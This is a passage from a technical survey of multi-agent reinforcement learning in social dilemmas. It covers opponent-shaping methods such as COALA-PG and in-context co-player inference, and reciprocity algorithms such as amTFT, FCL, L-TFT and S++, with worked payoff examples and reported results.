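Harsher extortioners can stop learning before they reach full cooperation. Forgiveness rises faster than a at first, which lowers reciprocity. If the agents start at a = 0.6, an extortion factor of 7, their reciprocity falls to 1/2 and learning stops when they cooperate in just under a quarter of rounds. With small steps, the pair reaches full cooperation only if the initial factor is below about 4.6. Extortion leads to cooperation in this model because it includes reciprocity, and very harsh extortion includes too little of it.

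### What naive learners add to the population

In a group of only learning-aware agents, no agent can watch another learn, so their gradients contain no information about how defecting now will change a co-player later. In 32 runs, these groups remained in mutual defection. Groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation.

Naive learners make mutual defection unstable. When two learning-aware agents always defect, they can gain only by changing how they respond after a round in which they defected and the co-player cooperated. Naive learners still cooperate now and then, and cooperating in response teaches them to cooperate more often. Meulemans and colleagues started agents close to constant defection and found that they quickly learned to shape the naive learners, then took longer to cooperate with each other.

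Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started with it moved away from it because other policies shape naive learners faster, but these agents still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains the odd result that pairs of LOLA agents scored poorly when they looked 20 steps ahead. LOLA forecasts its co-player's learning by applying naive updates to the co-player's current policy. After a few updates, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is another LOLA agent, so both pressures act on LOLA. After 20, the simulated learner has moved too far from the real one.

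The LOLA agents scored low because each was trying to extort the other, not because they had simply learned to defect. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by freezing one of the 20-step policies and training a new naive learner against it, and the frozen policy extorted the learner. Adding the naive gradient to the update improved the LOLA agents' results.

The short-sighted agents that Meulemans and colleagues call essential for full cooperation are essential only for their kind of training. LOLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment agents can reach cooperation in self-play because their update rules already assume that a co-player will respond to incentives.

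### How COALA-PG credits an action

Meulemans and colleagues derived an estimator for games without exact gradients, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). Like SHAPER, it trains a single network that retains information from earlier matches, but it uses policy gradients instead of evolution.

The difficulty it addresses is that naive learners update from a batch of parallel games. Suppose there are B games. An action in one of them has only about 1/B of the influence on the co-player's update, but the updated co-player then appears in all B games. COALA-PG accounts for both facts:

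gradient = E[ Σ ∇ log π(action) × (C + F) / B ]

The sum runs over every action in every parallel game. For each action, C is the agent's reward from the rest of the current match in that game, and F is its total reward from all later matches in all B games.

Suppose the agent plays B = 16 games in parallel, and a generous move in one of them loses it 1 point now. The move also changes the co-player's update slightly, so that the agent later earns 0.1 more in each of the 16 games. The total gain is 1.6 points, so the move is worthwhile. The table compares COALA-PG with the M-FOS rule, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its public code, and with a version that ignores the other parallel games.

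| Rule | Credit for the generous move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | (−1 + 1.6) / 16 | +0.04 |
| M-FOS | −1 + 1.6 / 16 | −0.90 |
| Each game considered separately | (−1 + 0.1) / 16 | −0.06 |

M-FOS counts the benefit in all the games, but gives the current match 16 times the weight it should. This hides the agent's influence on its co-player more as the batch gets larger.

COALA-PG needs no higher derivatives because, like M-FOS, it treats the co-player's learning as part of the environment. The agent tries different actions, lets the co-player learn from the resulting games, and observes whether its own later rewards rise. It differentiates only the log-probabilities of its own actions. The drawback, which M-FOS shares, is that it has to play through many complete learning histories.

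Meulemans and colleagues proved that a special case of COALA-PG estimates nearly the same gradient as multi-step LOLA. The main differences are that COALA-PG accounts for the noise in the co-player's updates and counts rewards along the whole learning history, not just after the last update. They acknowledge that differentiating through an accurate model can provide more detailed information, but this detail can be harmful if the model is inaccurate.

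### Results against naive and learning-aware agents

In the IPD experiments, Meulemans and colleagues trained recurrent networks over lifetimes of 20 matches of ten rounds each. Three quarters of an agent's co-players were naive learners, and the rest were other learning-aware agents. The agents had to work out from play which kind they faced.

COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another and extorted the naive learners. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents led them to cooperate early in a lifetime and exploited that cooperation near the end, much like the three-stage plan in the previous section. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning and earned less. In mixed groups, agents trained with either alternative rule ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents in groups without naive learners. These results come from five runs per method.

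The M-FOS comparison tests the learning rule, since all the agents used the same network. It is consistent with the earlier finding that M-FOS agents cooperate when they can use exact returns and their gradual self-play curriculum.

A single COALA-PG agent was enough to make an M-FOS agent cooperate when each also trained against naive learners. They scored 0.850 and 0.853, close to 1, the score for full cooperation, so the M-FOS agent gained practically nothing at its partner's expense. However, its training rule had already failed in this game, so it may have been poor at exploiting other agents.

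If each of the 3,000 updates involved 128 co-players, as the listed settings suggest, and 16 parallel games of 200 rounds with each, training one agent on the IPD with this method took about 1.2 billion rounds. That is far fewer than SHAPER needed but more than LOQA, which doesn't learn to influence a co-player over a whole lifetime.

The larger environment, CleanUp-lite, is a two-player game with an orchard and a polluted river. Picking an apple earns 1 point, but apples grow more slowly as dirt accumulates and stop growing once the river has three patches of dirt. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each agent prefers the other to do it. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps.

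COALA-PG agents trained against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive learners nevertheless earned more than they did with agents trained by the alternative rules. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents playing each other earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than agents trained by the M-FOS rule or the rule that considers each game separately. Because beginners would have learned this game too slowly, the naive learners in the mixed groups started as copies of the learning-aware agents and learned for only five matches. The results are evidence that the mechanism can work beyond single-move choices, though the co-players were much more capable than the random beginners in the IPD.

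### Adapting within one game

The COALA-PG experiments still depend on dividing agents into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division by using in-context learning, in which a network adapts its behaviour to what it has seen in the current game while its parameters stay fixed.

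An agent that adapts this way resembles a naive learner within a game, so a co-player can extort it. The same agent can also learn to extort others over the course of training, because its parameters change between games.

In their experiments, each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. The fixed strategies remember only the previous round, and their five cooperation probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each game has 100 rounds, and the agent isn't told who its co-player is. To do well, it has to infer the co-player's strategy and adjust to it before the game ends.

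Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy gradient method with no model of the co-player. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward.

1. The network learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.
2. During play, it simulates the next 15 rounds after each possible action to estimate the action's value Q.
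3. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to p × exp(βQ), where p is the probability the network predicts for its own action.
4. After 20,000 games, the researchers train a new network on all the games collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

The network learns to predict the improved policy, which becomes the starting point for the next improvement. With β = 0.01, each cycle changes the policy only slightly. If cooperating appears to be worth 10 points more than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by about 10%.

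Agents trained by either method converged to cooperation with each other. PPI needed far fewer rounds of actual play, about 80 million across its initial training and 30 cycles. A2C agents had not yet converged at iteration 70,000, which corresponds to 29 billion rounds if each iteration used the listed batch of 4,096 games. PPI also uses computation to simulate rounds, but these require no interaction with a co-player.

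### Why hiding identities helped

Weis and colleagues tested two changes to this set-up, with ten runs each. In the first, the agent received a description of its co-player before the game. The description listed the exact cooperation probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros for a learning agent. In the second, the agents trained only against another learning agent. Both changes led to mutual defection under both A2C and PPI.

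The proposed explanation is that agents learn to adapt within a game only if they have to. An agent that already knows which fixed strategy it faces can learn the right reply directly. An agent with only one learning partner doesn't face a variety of strategies that it must tell apart. If agents don't adapt, their co-players can't extort them, and they learn to defect just as naive learners do.

The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits another. A label lets the agent keep its behaviour towards learners separate from what it learned against fixed strategies. Some of those strategies reward cooperation, and without labels the habit of responding to such rewards may carry over to games against learners. This could help cooperation even if neither agent learned to extort. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing its initial training data with random moves, so that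 test changed two things.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a network of agents that choose their partners. Cooperation was harder to learn when agents knew who their opponents were, but for a different reason. A cooperative agent had to learn to avoid exploitation by each of several partners, while a defector could profit from learning to exploit just one. Agents relied less on identity when they could see five or ten past actions instead of one. Both studies suggest that hiding identities can help during training, although recognising a known exploiter would presumably still be useful afterwards.

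### Testing the steps separately

To check that extortion was responsible for the cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the proposed steps one at a time. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a single game, the agent identified its opponent's strategy and switched to the best response.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by making it cooperate on unfair terms. With PPI, the extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, slightly less than mutual cooperation would have earned. When both agents used A2C, the extortioner averaged about 1.25, which leaves its victim with at most 0.5. Against a constant cooperator, a fixed policy would earn the same if it answered cooperation with cooperation three quarters of the time and always answered defection with defection. The A2C agent seems to have learned something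 less regular, which Weis and colleagues describe as a complex adversarial strategy. They could not tell whether A2C had made the extortioner more skilled or its victim easier to extort.

Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other. Under PPI, each made the other more cooperative as a game went on. The parameter updates reinforced this change, and the agents became more cooperative from one game to the next. Under A2C, pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

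The sequence is good evidence that mutual extortion can produce cooperation, but weaker evidence that this happens when all the pressures act at once in the mixed pool. Some support comes from agents that Weis and colleagues examined partway through mixed training. These agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

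### Whether the final agents remain exploitable

In this account, an agent has to be exploitable at some stage for cooperation to emerge. Other agents can't extort a co-player that always defects, but they can't teach it to cooperate either, because both require it to respond to incentives.

A cooperative agent could be exploitable at one stage of learning and still finish with a policy like tit-for-tat, which no co-player can outscore in the long run.

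But the mixed pool may prevent that. Half of the games are against fixed strategies, some of which offer unfair terms. Suppose one returns cooperation three quarters of the time and never forgives a defection. The agent gets 0.5 per round if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects, so training rewards it for accepting these terms. Since opponents aren't labeled, an exploiter could behave like this fixed strategy and earn 1.25 per round. The agent would then get half a point less per round than under mutual cooperation, but half a point more than under mutual defection.

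Playing against other learners could teach the agent to hold out for better terms, but only when it can tell that the co-player might change its behavior. A patient exploiter would give no sign that it might, so the final agents are probably still vulnerable to extortion, though well protected against simple defection.

Weis and colleagues didn't freeze the agents from the mixed pool and train a new exploiter against them, which would settle the question. The successful attacks were on agents that had trained only against fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues also report no games between agents from separate training runs, so the cooperating pairs may rely on behavior they learned together. Meulemans and colleagues likewise didn't train a new exploiter against their final agents. They expect COALA-PG to extort LOLA, because COALA-PG could learn from many complete LOLA learning histories while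 LOLA received none of COALA-PG's updates, but they didn't test this.

The theory of PPI offers no guarantee against exploitation. Weis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, its training process has at least one resting point. If the agents' predictions are perfect at such a point, each agent plays a best response according to those predictions. But "perfect" here only means correct for situations that actually occur. An agent may keep defecting because it wrongly expects cooperation to go unrewarded. A cooperative agent's predictions may also be wrong for situations its usual partner never creates, and an exploiter can seek out those situations.

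### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues ran all their experiments on the IPD, using a recurrent network with 128 hidden units. The study contains no language model, although VentureBeat described the method as training "an LLM agent". Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach should suit language models because these models already learn in context and train on varied data.

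Random strategies with one round of memory cover the IPD fairly well because each has only five parameters. In CleanUp-lite, most random policies would wander without responding to the other agent, so an agent trained against them would have little reason to learn about its co-player. Applying the method there would require building or training a varied pool of competent co-players.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports mutual cooperation between language models, but this only indirectly supports the mechanism Weis and colleagues propose. The shaper and its naive co-player received 5.88 and 2.86 per round, compared with 1 each for ordinary pairs. This required altering the shaper's payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that two selfish extortioners would cooperate. The co-player also learned through parameter updates, whereas the proposed mechanism relies on adaptation within a game.

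## Algorithms that cooperate first and punish defection

The agents described so far have to discover reciprocity through training, as LOLA agents do when they learn tit-for-tat. A designer can instead build reciprocity in. The agent works out how both players would cooperate, plays its own part, and punishes the co-player for not doing the same. This is easy in the IPD, where each move is either cooperation or defection. In most games, the agent first has to learn which behaviour is cooperative, how to tell a defection from a harmless variation, and how long to punish.

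### Learning algorithms that form an equilibrium

Agents built by different designers need not use the same learning algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, therefore treat each designer's choice of algorithm as a move in a game. They look for a pair of algorithms that meets three conditions in every game of a given class, even though neither agent knows at the start which game it is playing:

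- The algorithms form a learning equilibrium, so neither designer gains by switching.
- If both agents follow their algorithms, each soon averages at least what it would get in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.
- If one agent deviates, the deviation soon stops paying.

"Soon" means within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions k, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the largest shortfall or gain that counts as negligible and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

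Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such a pair exists for every repeated two-player game in which each agent sees the other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm has three parts.

1. For k² rounds, the agents try every combination of actions in a fixed order, which reveals all the payoffs.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.
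3. If the co-player departs from this plan at any point, the agent ignores its own payoffs and tries to minimise the co-player's.

Punishment is harder to choose when the co-player deviates before the agent knows the payoffs. The agent then assumes that every untried combination of actions would give the co-player the lowest possible payoff, and chooses its punishment on that basis. If the punishment works less well than expected, the players have tried a new combination and the agent has learned its payoff. This can happen at most k² times. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent finds the right punishment within two rounds.

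The general guarantee allows far more time. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 3, and a tolerance of 0.1 points per round, the proof allows about 370 million rounds for each payoff the punisher has to learn. The bound shows that the time needed doesn't grow explosively with the size of the game, but it isn't an estimate of how long punishment takes.

The basic version also does not guarantee cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-shot equilibrium is mutual defection, so two agents that follow the algorithm try all four combinations of actions and then defect forever. A second version, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call a Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, replaces the Nash equilibrium with the joint action that maximises the sum of payoffs. If that action gives one agent less than it could secure on its own, the other compensates it with a payment. The prisoner's dilemma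 needs no payments because both agents gain equally, so the agents cooperate from the fifth round.

Two games show why the agents must be able to see each other's payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 |
| Game 2, Top | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

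The row player's payoffs are the same in both games. Game 1's only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, and game 2's is Top and Left. If the row player can't see the column player's payoffs, the column player can act in game 2 as though it were game 1. The row player then settles on Bottom and gets 1 instead of 6, while the column player gets 10 instead of 9. No pair of algorithms can satisfy the definition in both games.

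### Measuring defection by what the co-player gains

In games like the Coin Game, a co-player can cooperate in many different ways. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) addressed this with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent does all its learning beforehand, then plays one long game with an unknown co-player.

It trains two policies in self-play, a cooperative one that maximises the sum of rewards and a selfish one that maximises each agent's own reward. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running account of the co-player's gains from deviating:

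debit = co-player's expected return after its actual move − its expected return after the cooperative move

The agent estimates both expected returns by simulating many continuations of the game after each of the two moves, with both agents cooperating from then on. Once the total debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps, with k large enough that the co-player loses more than α times what it gained. The agent then cooperates again.

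In the IPD with payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and 0, a player gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 point in each round of mutual defection, both compared with mutual cooperation. With α = 1.5, the punishment therefore lasts two rounds. A constant defector gets 0, −2 and −2 in each three-round cycle, an average of −1.33, so it would do better by cooperating. But the agent gets −3, −2 and −2, which is a third of a point per round less than under permanent mutual defection. This loss continues for as long as the agent keeps returning to cooperation, whereas tit-for-tat loses only a single point. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every punishment, which would make the losses increasingly rare.

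A co-player with full knowledge of the game provably does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates. The proof assumes that values are exact, that the selfish policy is an equilibrium over any finite stretch of play, that the loss from ending cooperation outweighs the benefit of any single deviation, and that all cooperative policies divide the gains in the same way.

The Coin Game tournament below compares amTFT with its two component policies and with a version of grim trigger that counts any move outside its own cooperative policy as a defection. Scores are average totals per game.

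| Agent | Score against itself | Score against the selfish policy | Co-player's score if it cooperates | Co-player's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Grim trigger failed even with a copy of itself. There are often several equally short routes to a coin, and grim trigger treated the choice of a different route as a defection. amTFT doesn't count that choice against the co-player, because it doesn't change the co-player's expected return.

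A selfish co-player gets 32 points against amTFT, half of what it would get by cooperating. Compared with mutual selfishness, though, it gains 30 points and the amTFT agent loses 16, so by that baseline it still exploits the agent.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then froze each agent and trained a new selfish learner against it in the Coin Game. The learner came to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to take every coin when paired with the selfish policy. Against amTFT it learned to cooperate, which gave both agents a higher score than mutual selfishness. This is stronger evidence than the tournament because the learner could search for a way to exploit amTFT, but it covers only one learning method in one game. In their other game, a version of Pong with social-dilemma rewards, training was too unstable for this test.

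### Cooperating before training is finished

An amTFT agent needs a simulator and a period of safe training. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement for games that the agents play repeatedly from the beginning. Its algorithm, FCL, learns cooperation and retaliation together while playing the real games.

Each FCL agent uses Q-learning to fill one table of values for the joint plan with the highest total reward. For every player, it fills two more, one for the most that player could earn by defecting on the plan (V_d) and one for the most it could earn while all the others try to hold it down (V_r). With V_c as the payoff for cooperating, the number of games for which the others must retaliate is

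K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up

In the prisoner's dilemma, this is (0 + 1)/(−1 + 2) = 1. A defector then averages (0 − 2)/2 = −1, the same as it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to stop. Jacq and colleagues found that one extra retaliation made FCL much more robust to selfish learners. In this example, the extra retaliation lowers the defector's average to −1.33.

The algorithm is for symmetric games, where swapping the players' policies swaps their payoffs. If the plan with the highest total payoff favours one player, the agents take turns in the favoured role. In one of the test games, a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3. By alternating these roles, the agents average 3.5 each, compared with −1 each if both always cooperated.

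Jacq and colleagues proved that FCL is a learning equilibrium for all repeated symmetric games. The guarantee is about the long run and doesn't limit how much an FCL agent can lose while its tables are still inaccurate. The agents also have to see all actions and rewards, and the proof doesn't cover two players that defect together.

FCL's strongest requirement is that agents share an exploration schedule. A learner has to try random moves, which look like defections, so FCL agents use a common random seed to determine when they all explore. They do not retaliate for moves made at those times. A selfish agent that knows the schedule could defect freely during exploration, although these opportunities become rarer as training goes on.

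In tests on four matrix games and four small grid games, with 20 runs each, neither Q-learning nor a policy gradient learner earned more against FCL than another FCL agent did. In a three-player cake-division game, a lone robber gets half the cake and each player gets a third if all share, but a Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to share. All these co-players were naive, so the experiments show that FCL deters ordinary selfish learning, but its resistance to more calculating agents is supported only by the proof.

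### Testing whether a co-player is cheating

Agents without a shared exploration schedule have to judge from behaviour whether an odd move was exploration or defection. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat this as a statistical question. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), starts with a welfare function, a measure of common welfare that in the experiments is the sum of rewards. The agent learns one policy that maximises this function and another that minimises the co-player's reward.

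After every episode, an L-TFT agent compares two explanations of its co-player's recent moves. One is that the co-player is learning to maximise the same welfare function, with an unknown amount of exploration. The other is a flexible model fitted to those moves. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the co-player isn't cooperating and punishes it for one episode. The agent announces the punishment, and a co-player that also uses L-TFT keeps cooperating during it instead of retaliating.

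A simpler test shows why it is hard to decide how much evidence of cheating to require. Suppose an honest learner defects by accident in 5% of rounds, a cheat defects at random in 20%, and the agent counts defections over 20 rounds.

| Defections that trigger punishment | Honest learner punished | Cheat missed | Defections an exploiter can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 7% | 1 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 21% | 2 |
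| 4 or more | 2% | 41% | 3 |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 63% | 4 |

If four defections in 20 rounds trigger punishment, an agent that knows this rule can defect exactly three times in every 20 rounds without being punished. It gains 3 points and its victim loses 6. A stricter rule reduces this loss but punishes honest learners more often. If an honest learner is wrongly punished for 20 rounds and cooperates throughout, it loses 40 points and the punisher gains 20. An owner may therefore have a selfish reason to make its agent punish too readily.

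Clifton and Riché found signs of both problems in the IPD. They built an exploiter that runs a copy of L-TFT's test on its own behaviour, cooperates when the copy predicts that it would be caught, and otherwise acts selfishly. The parameter q sets how much evidence the test needs, from 0.55 (least) to 0.95 (most). The exploiter's q is a guess at the agent's setting, and a higher guess makes the exploiter act selfishly more often. The scores are averages per round over the first 4,000 rounds.

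| L-TFT agent | Co-player | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.95 | L-TFT, q = 0.95 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| q = 0.55 | L-TFT, q = 0.55 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| q = 0.55 | L-TFT, q = 0.95 | −0.98 | −1.38 |
| q = 0.95 | Exploiter, q = 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| q = 0.55 | Exploiter, q = 0.95 | −0.91 | −1.81 |

Two suspicious agents do worse than two trusting ones, but when a suspicious agent plays a trusting one, the suspicious agent gains and the trusting one loses. The bold exploiter also gains against a trusting agent, but it does badly against a suspicious one.

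If one owner chooses q for its L-TFT agent and the other chooses between L-TFT and the exploiter at various settings, the only equilibrium is mixed. The first owner uses q = 0.95 88% of the time and q = 0.55 otherwise. The second mostly deploys a suspicious L-TFT agent but uses the bold exploiter 12% of the time. Their average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, respectively. Many of the payoff differences behind this equilibrium are close to the standard errors (up to 0.1), so the exact proportions mean little.

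The losses were temporary. With longer training, L-TFT reached mutual cooperation with every version of itself and of the exploiter, and both agents averaged about −1. A naive learner never reached mutual cooperation with L-TFT, so L-TFT kept punishing it and earned little itself. The exploiter considered only its immediate prospects, whereas a purpose-trained exploiter could plan much further ahead.

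### Limiting losses without seeing the co-player's payoffs

The designs described so far require the co-player's rewards to recognise or punish defection. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) presents M-Qubed, a learner that uses only the co-player's moves and its own payoffs. M-Qubed has no explicit rule for punishing, but it can learn to reciprocate because its state includes the last joint action.

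M-Qubed combines three tendencies. It learns action values from experience and usually plays the best action. Like the optimistic Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues, it starts with high value estimates, in this case the highest possible. To limit the risk, it tracks its losses relative to its maximin value, the average it can guarantee whatever the co-player does. It switches to the strategy that guarantees this value with probability

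(losses so far / loss limit)¹⁰

The probability that M-Qubed plays safe is 0.1% when its losses are at half the limit and 35% at nine tenths of it. Once losses reach the limit, it plays safe forever. Its long-run average therefore can't fall below the maximin value, even against a co-player that knows its probabilities in advance. Against such a co-player in rock, paper, scissors, M-Qubed took about 3,500 rounds to raise its average to the maximin value.

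With the published settings, M-Qubed's loss limit is between 200 and 400 points in a game with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 1. In Crandall and Goodrich's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives 0.2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each exploited round therefore loses 0.2 relative to the safe level, so M-Qubed could be exploited for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds before reaching the limit, whereas tit-for-tat defects after one.

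Crandall and Goodrich ran a tournament of 17 learning algorithms in 12 games, with 300,000 rounds per pairing. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff overall. It also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, but its average payoff there was only 0.30, a quarter of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to that for mutual cooperation. It did worst in games where an agent can profit by insisting on its favourite outcome. When Crandall and Goodrich removed M-Qubed's optimism, its success in games of conflicting interest nearly disappeared. Removing its safeguard had much less effect, because few of the ordinary learners could exploit M-Qubed without it.

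### Choosing among ready-made strategies

Few interactions last for thousands of rounds. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) proposed speeding up learning by having the agent choose among complete strategies, called experts, which already contain sensible plans. The agent then needs only enough rounds to find out which expert suits its co-player.

Regret can be a misleading measure of success because it holds the co-player's moves fixed. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs above, always cooperating earns 0.6 per round and always defecting earns 0.24, yet regret favours the defector. Crandall instead measures disappointment, which compares the agent's payoff with what its best expert would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start and the co-player had reacted. The cooperator's disappointment is zero, but an agent can't calculate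 its disappointment during play because it never sees how the co-player would have reacted.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes S++, an expert algorithm of this kind. S++ computes its experts from a description of the game that includes both players' payoffs. Five experts propose a joint plan and punish departures from it, five others follow such plans without punishing, and the rest include the maximin strategy and a simple learner. Some plans divide the gains fairly, and others favour S++.

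S++ selects experts by comparing them with an aspiration level, the average payoff it believes it can get. It considers only experts that could earn at least that much, follows one for m rounds, and then updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those m rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. One possible plan alternates between mutual cooperation and a round in which only S++ defects. S++ then averages 4 per round and the co-player 1.5, which is still better than mutual defection. If S++ has an aspiration level of 4, it rules out the fair plan of constant mutual cooperation, which gives it only 3. Suppose the co-player refuses the unfair plan and S++ averages 1 for five rounds. With λ = 0.9,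 the aspiration level falls to 0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 1 = 2.77, so S++ can now consider the fair plan.

Crandall and colleagues observed this pattern in Chicken. Two S++ agents each began by trying to dominate the other, then turned to fair strategies when this failed. S++ kept the better terms against weaker learners, but learned to give in to Bully, a strategy that insists on favourable terms for itself. The punishing experts in S++ deter defection, but a sufficiently stubborn co-player can still extort the algorithm.

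In a comparison of 25 algorithms over a wide range of two-player, two-action games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds, S++ ranked first or second on all six measures at every length. M-Qubed ranked 14th by average payoff after 100 rounds, 20th after 1,000 and 4th after 50,000, so its learning works but takes too long for most purposes. A generalised tit-for-tat fell from 11th to 22nd as the games got longer, because it doesn't adapt to its co-player. Bully was among the top three for average payoff at every length, but ranked only 20th for its worst result in the longest games, probably because some co-players never give in.

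### Results with human partners

Crandall and colleagues also tested S++ with human partners in four games of a little over 50 rounds each. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Human pairs also failed to cooperate consistently.

The researchers then let players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. They extended S++ into S#, which turns its current expert's plan into messages such as proposals or threats. It also favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal and meet its aspiration level. In the final study, with 66 participants, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between humans and between humans and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

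Two S# agents cooperated more consistently than any pair that included a human, and two S++ agents without messages cooperated about as much as human pairs with messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to loyalty and honesty. S# seldom abandoned cooperation once it was established, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many people defected after a run of mutual cooperation, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke promises. The participants weren't looking for weaknesses in S#, so the study can't show how it would fare against someone who had learned to manipulate its aspiration level.

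### When agents disagree about what is fair

An algorithm that punishes defection needs a standard for what counts as cooperation, and two agents may have different standards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) raises this objection. It argues that many games used to study cooperation have one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, while many real problems have several, and the parties disagree about which is best.

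Suppose two agents can follow plan A or plan B, and get 1 each if they punish one another.

| | Agent | Co-player | Sum | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Plan B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Mutual punishment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If an agent's welfare function is the sum of rewards and its co-player's favours whoever is worst off, the agent follows plan A and the co-player follows plan B. Each treats the other's behaviour as defection and punishes it, so both end up with less than either plan would have given them. Neither is selfish by its own standard, and detecting defection more accurately would only make the punishment more reliable.

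The algorithms above assume that this problem does not arise. Brafman and Tennenholtz give both agents the same rule for choosing between equilibria. The theorem for amTFT requires all cooperative policies to divide the gains in the same way, and FCL agents take turns in games where the players' positions are interchangeable. Clifton and Riché leave the choice of welfare function open. The IPD and the Coin Game are symmetric, so success in them is little evidence of how these agents would handle a dispute over fairness.

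Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one standard of fairness. If a co-player follows a different but acceptable standard, the agent treats it as a cooperator and can adopt that standard itself. In their experiments, this flexibility considerably increased cooperation. But a selfish co-player can exploit it by insisting on whichever acceptable standard suits it best. An agent that accepts more standards therefore has a lower risk of conflict but can lose more to a selfish co-player.

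In the example, suppose each owner decides whether its agent will be firm, accepting only its preferred plan, or flexible, accepting either plan. If both agents are flexible, they toss a coin.

| | Co-player firm | Co-player flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent firm | 1, 1 | 10, 2 |
| Agent flexible | 5, 5 | 7.5, 3.5 |

Each owner wants a firm agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is firm. The owners' choice of agent is therefore a game of Chicken, so the disagreement has moved from the agents to their owners. In the equilibrium where both owners randomise, both agents are firm, and therefore punish each other, 23% of the time.

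The owners could avoid this by agreeing on a welfare function before they deploy their agents, which Clifton and Riché consider the ideal solution. They point out that owners may then misrepresent their agents' preferences. If both sides agree to maximise the sum, the co-player's owner can claim that plan B is worth 8 to the co-player instead of 5. This raises the reported sum for plan B to 13, so the agents follow it instead of plan A.

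## Training against exploiters and comparing methods head to head

A trusting L-TFT agent loses most to a co-player that has learned how much it can defect without being punished. Designers can prepare the agent by training it against such a co-player as well as ordinary learners, so that it improves against something close to its worst case.

### A detective that looks for the best response

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces BRS, an algorithm meant to fix a weakness of POLA. POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so a co-player that keeps optimising for longer might exploit it. BRS trains the agent together with a second network, the detective, which learns to earn as much as possible against the agent.

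Retraining the detective after every change to the agent would take too long, so the detective takes the agent's policy as an input. In the Coin Game, this input is a summary of the agent's behavior. For each possible action, the algorithm simulates 16 four-step continuations of the game in which a random player takes that action first. The random player's average returns indicate how the agent tends to respond.

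Each iteration of BRS has three steps.

1. The detective plays an earlier version of the agent, with some noise added to its parameters, and updates to raise its own return.
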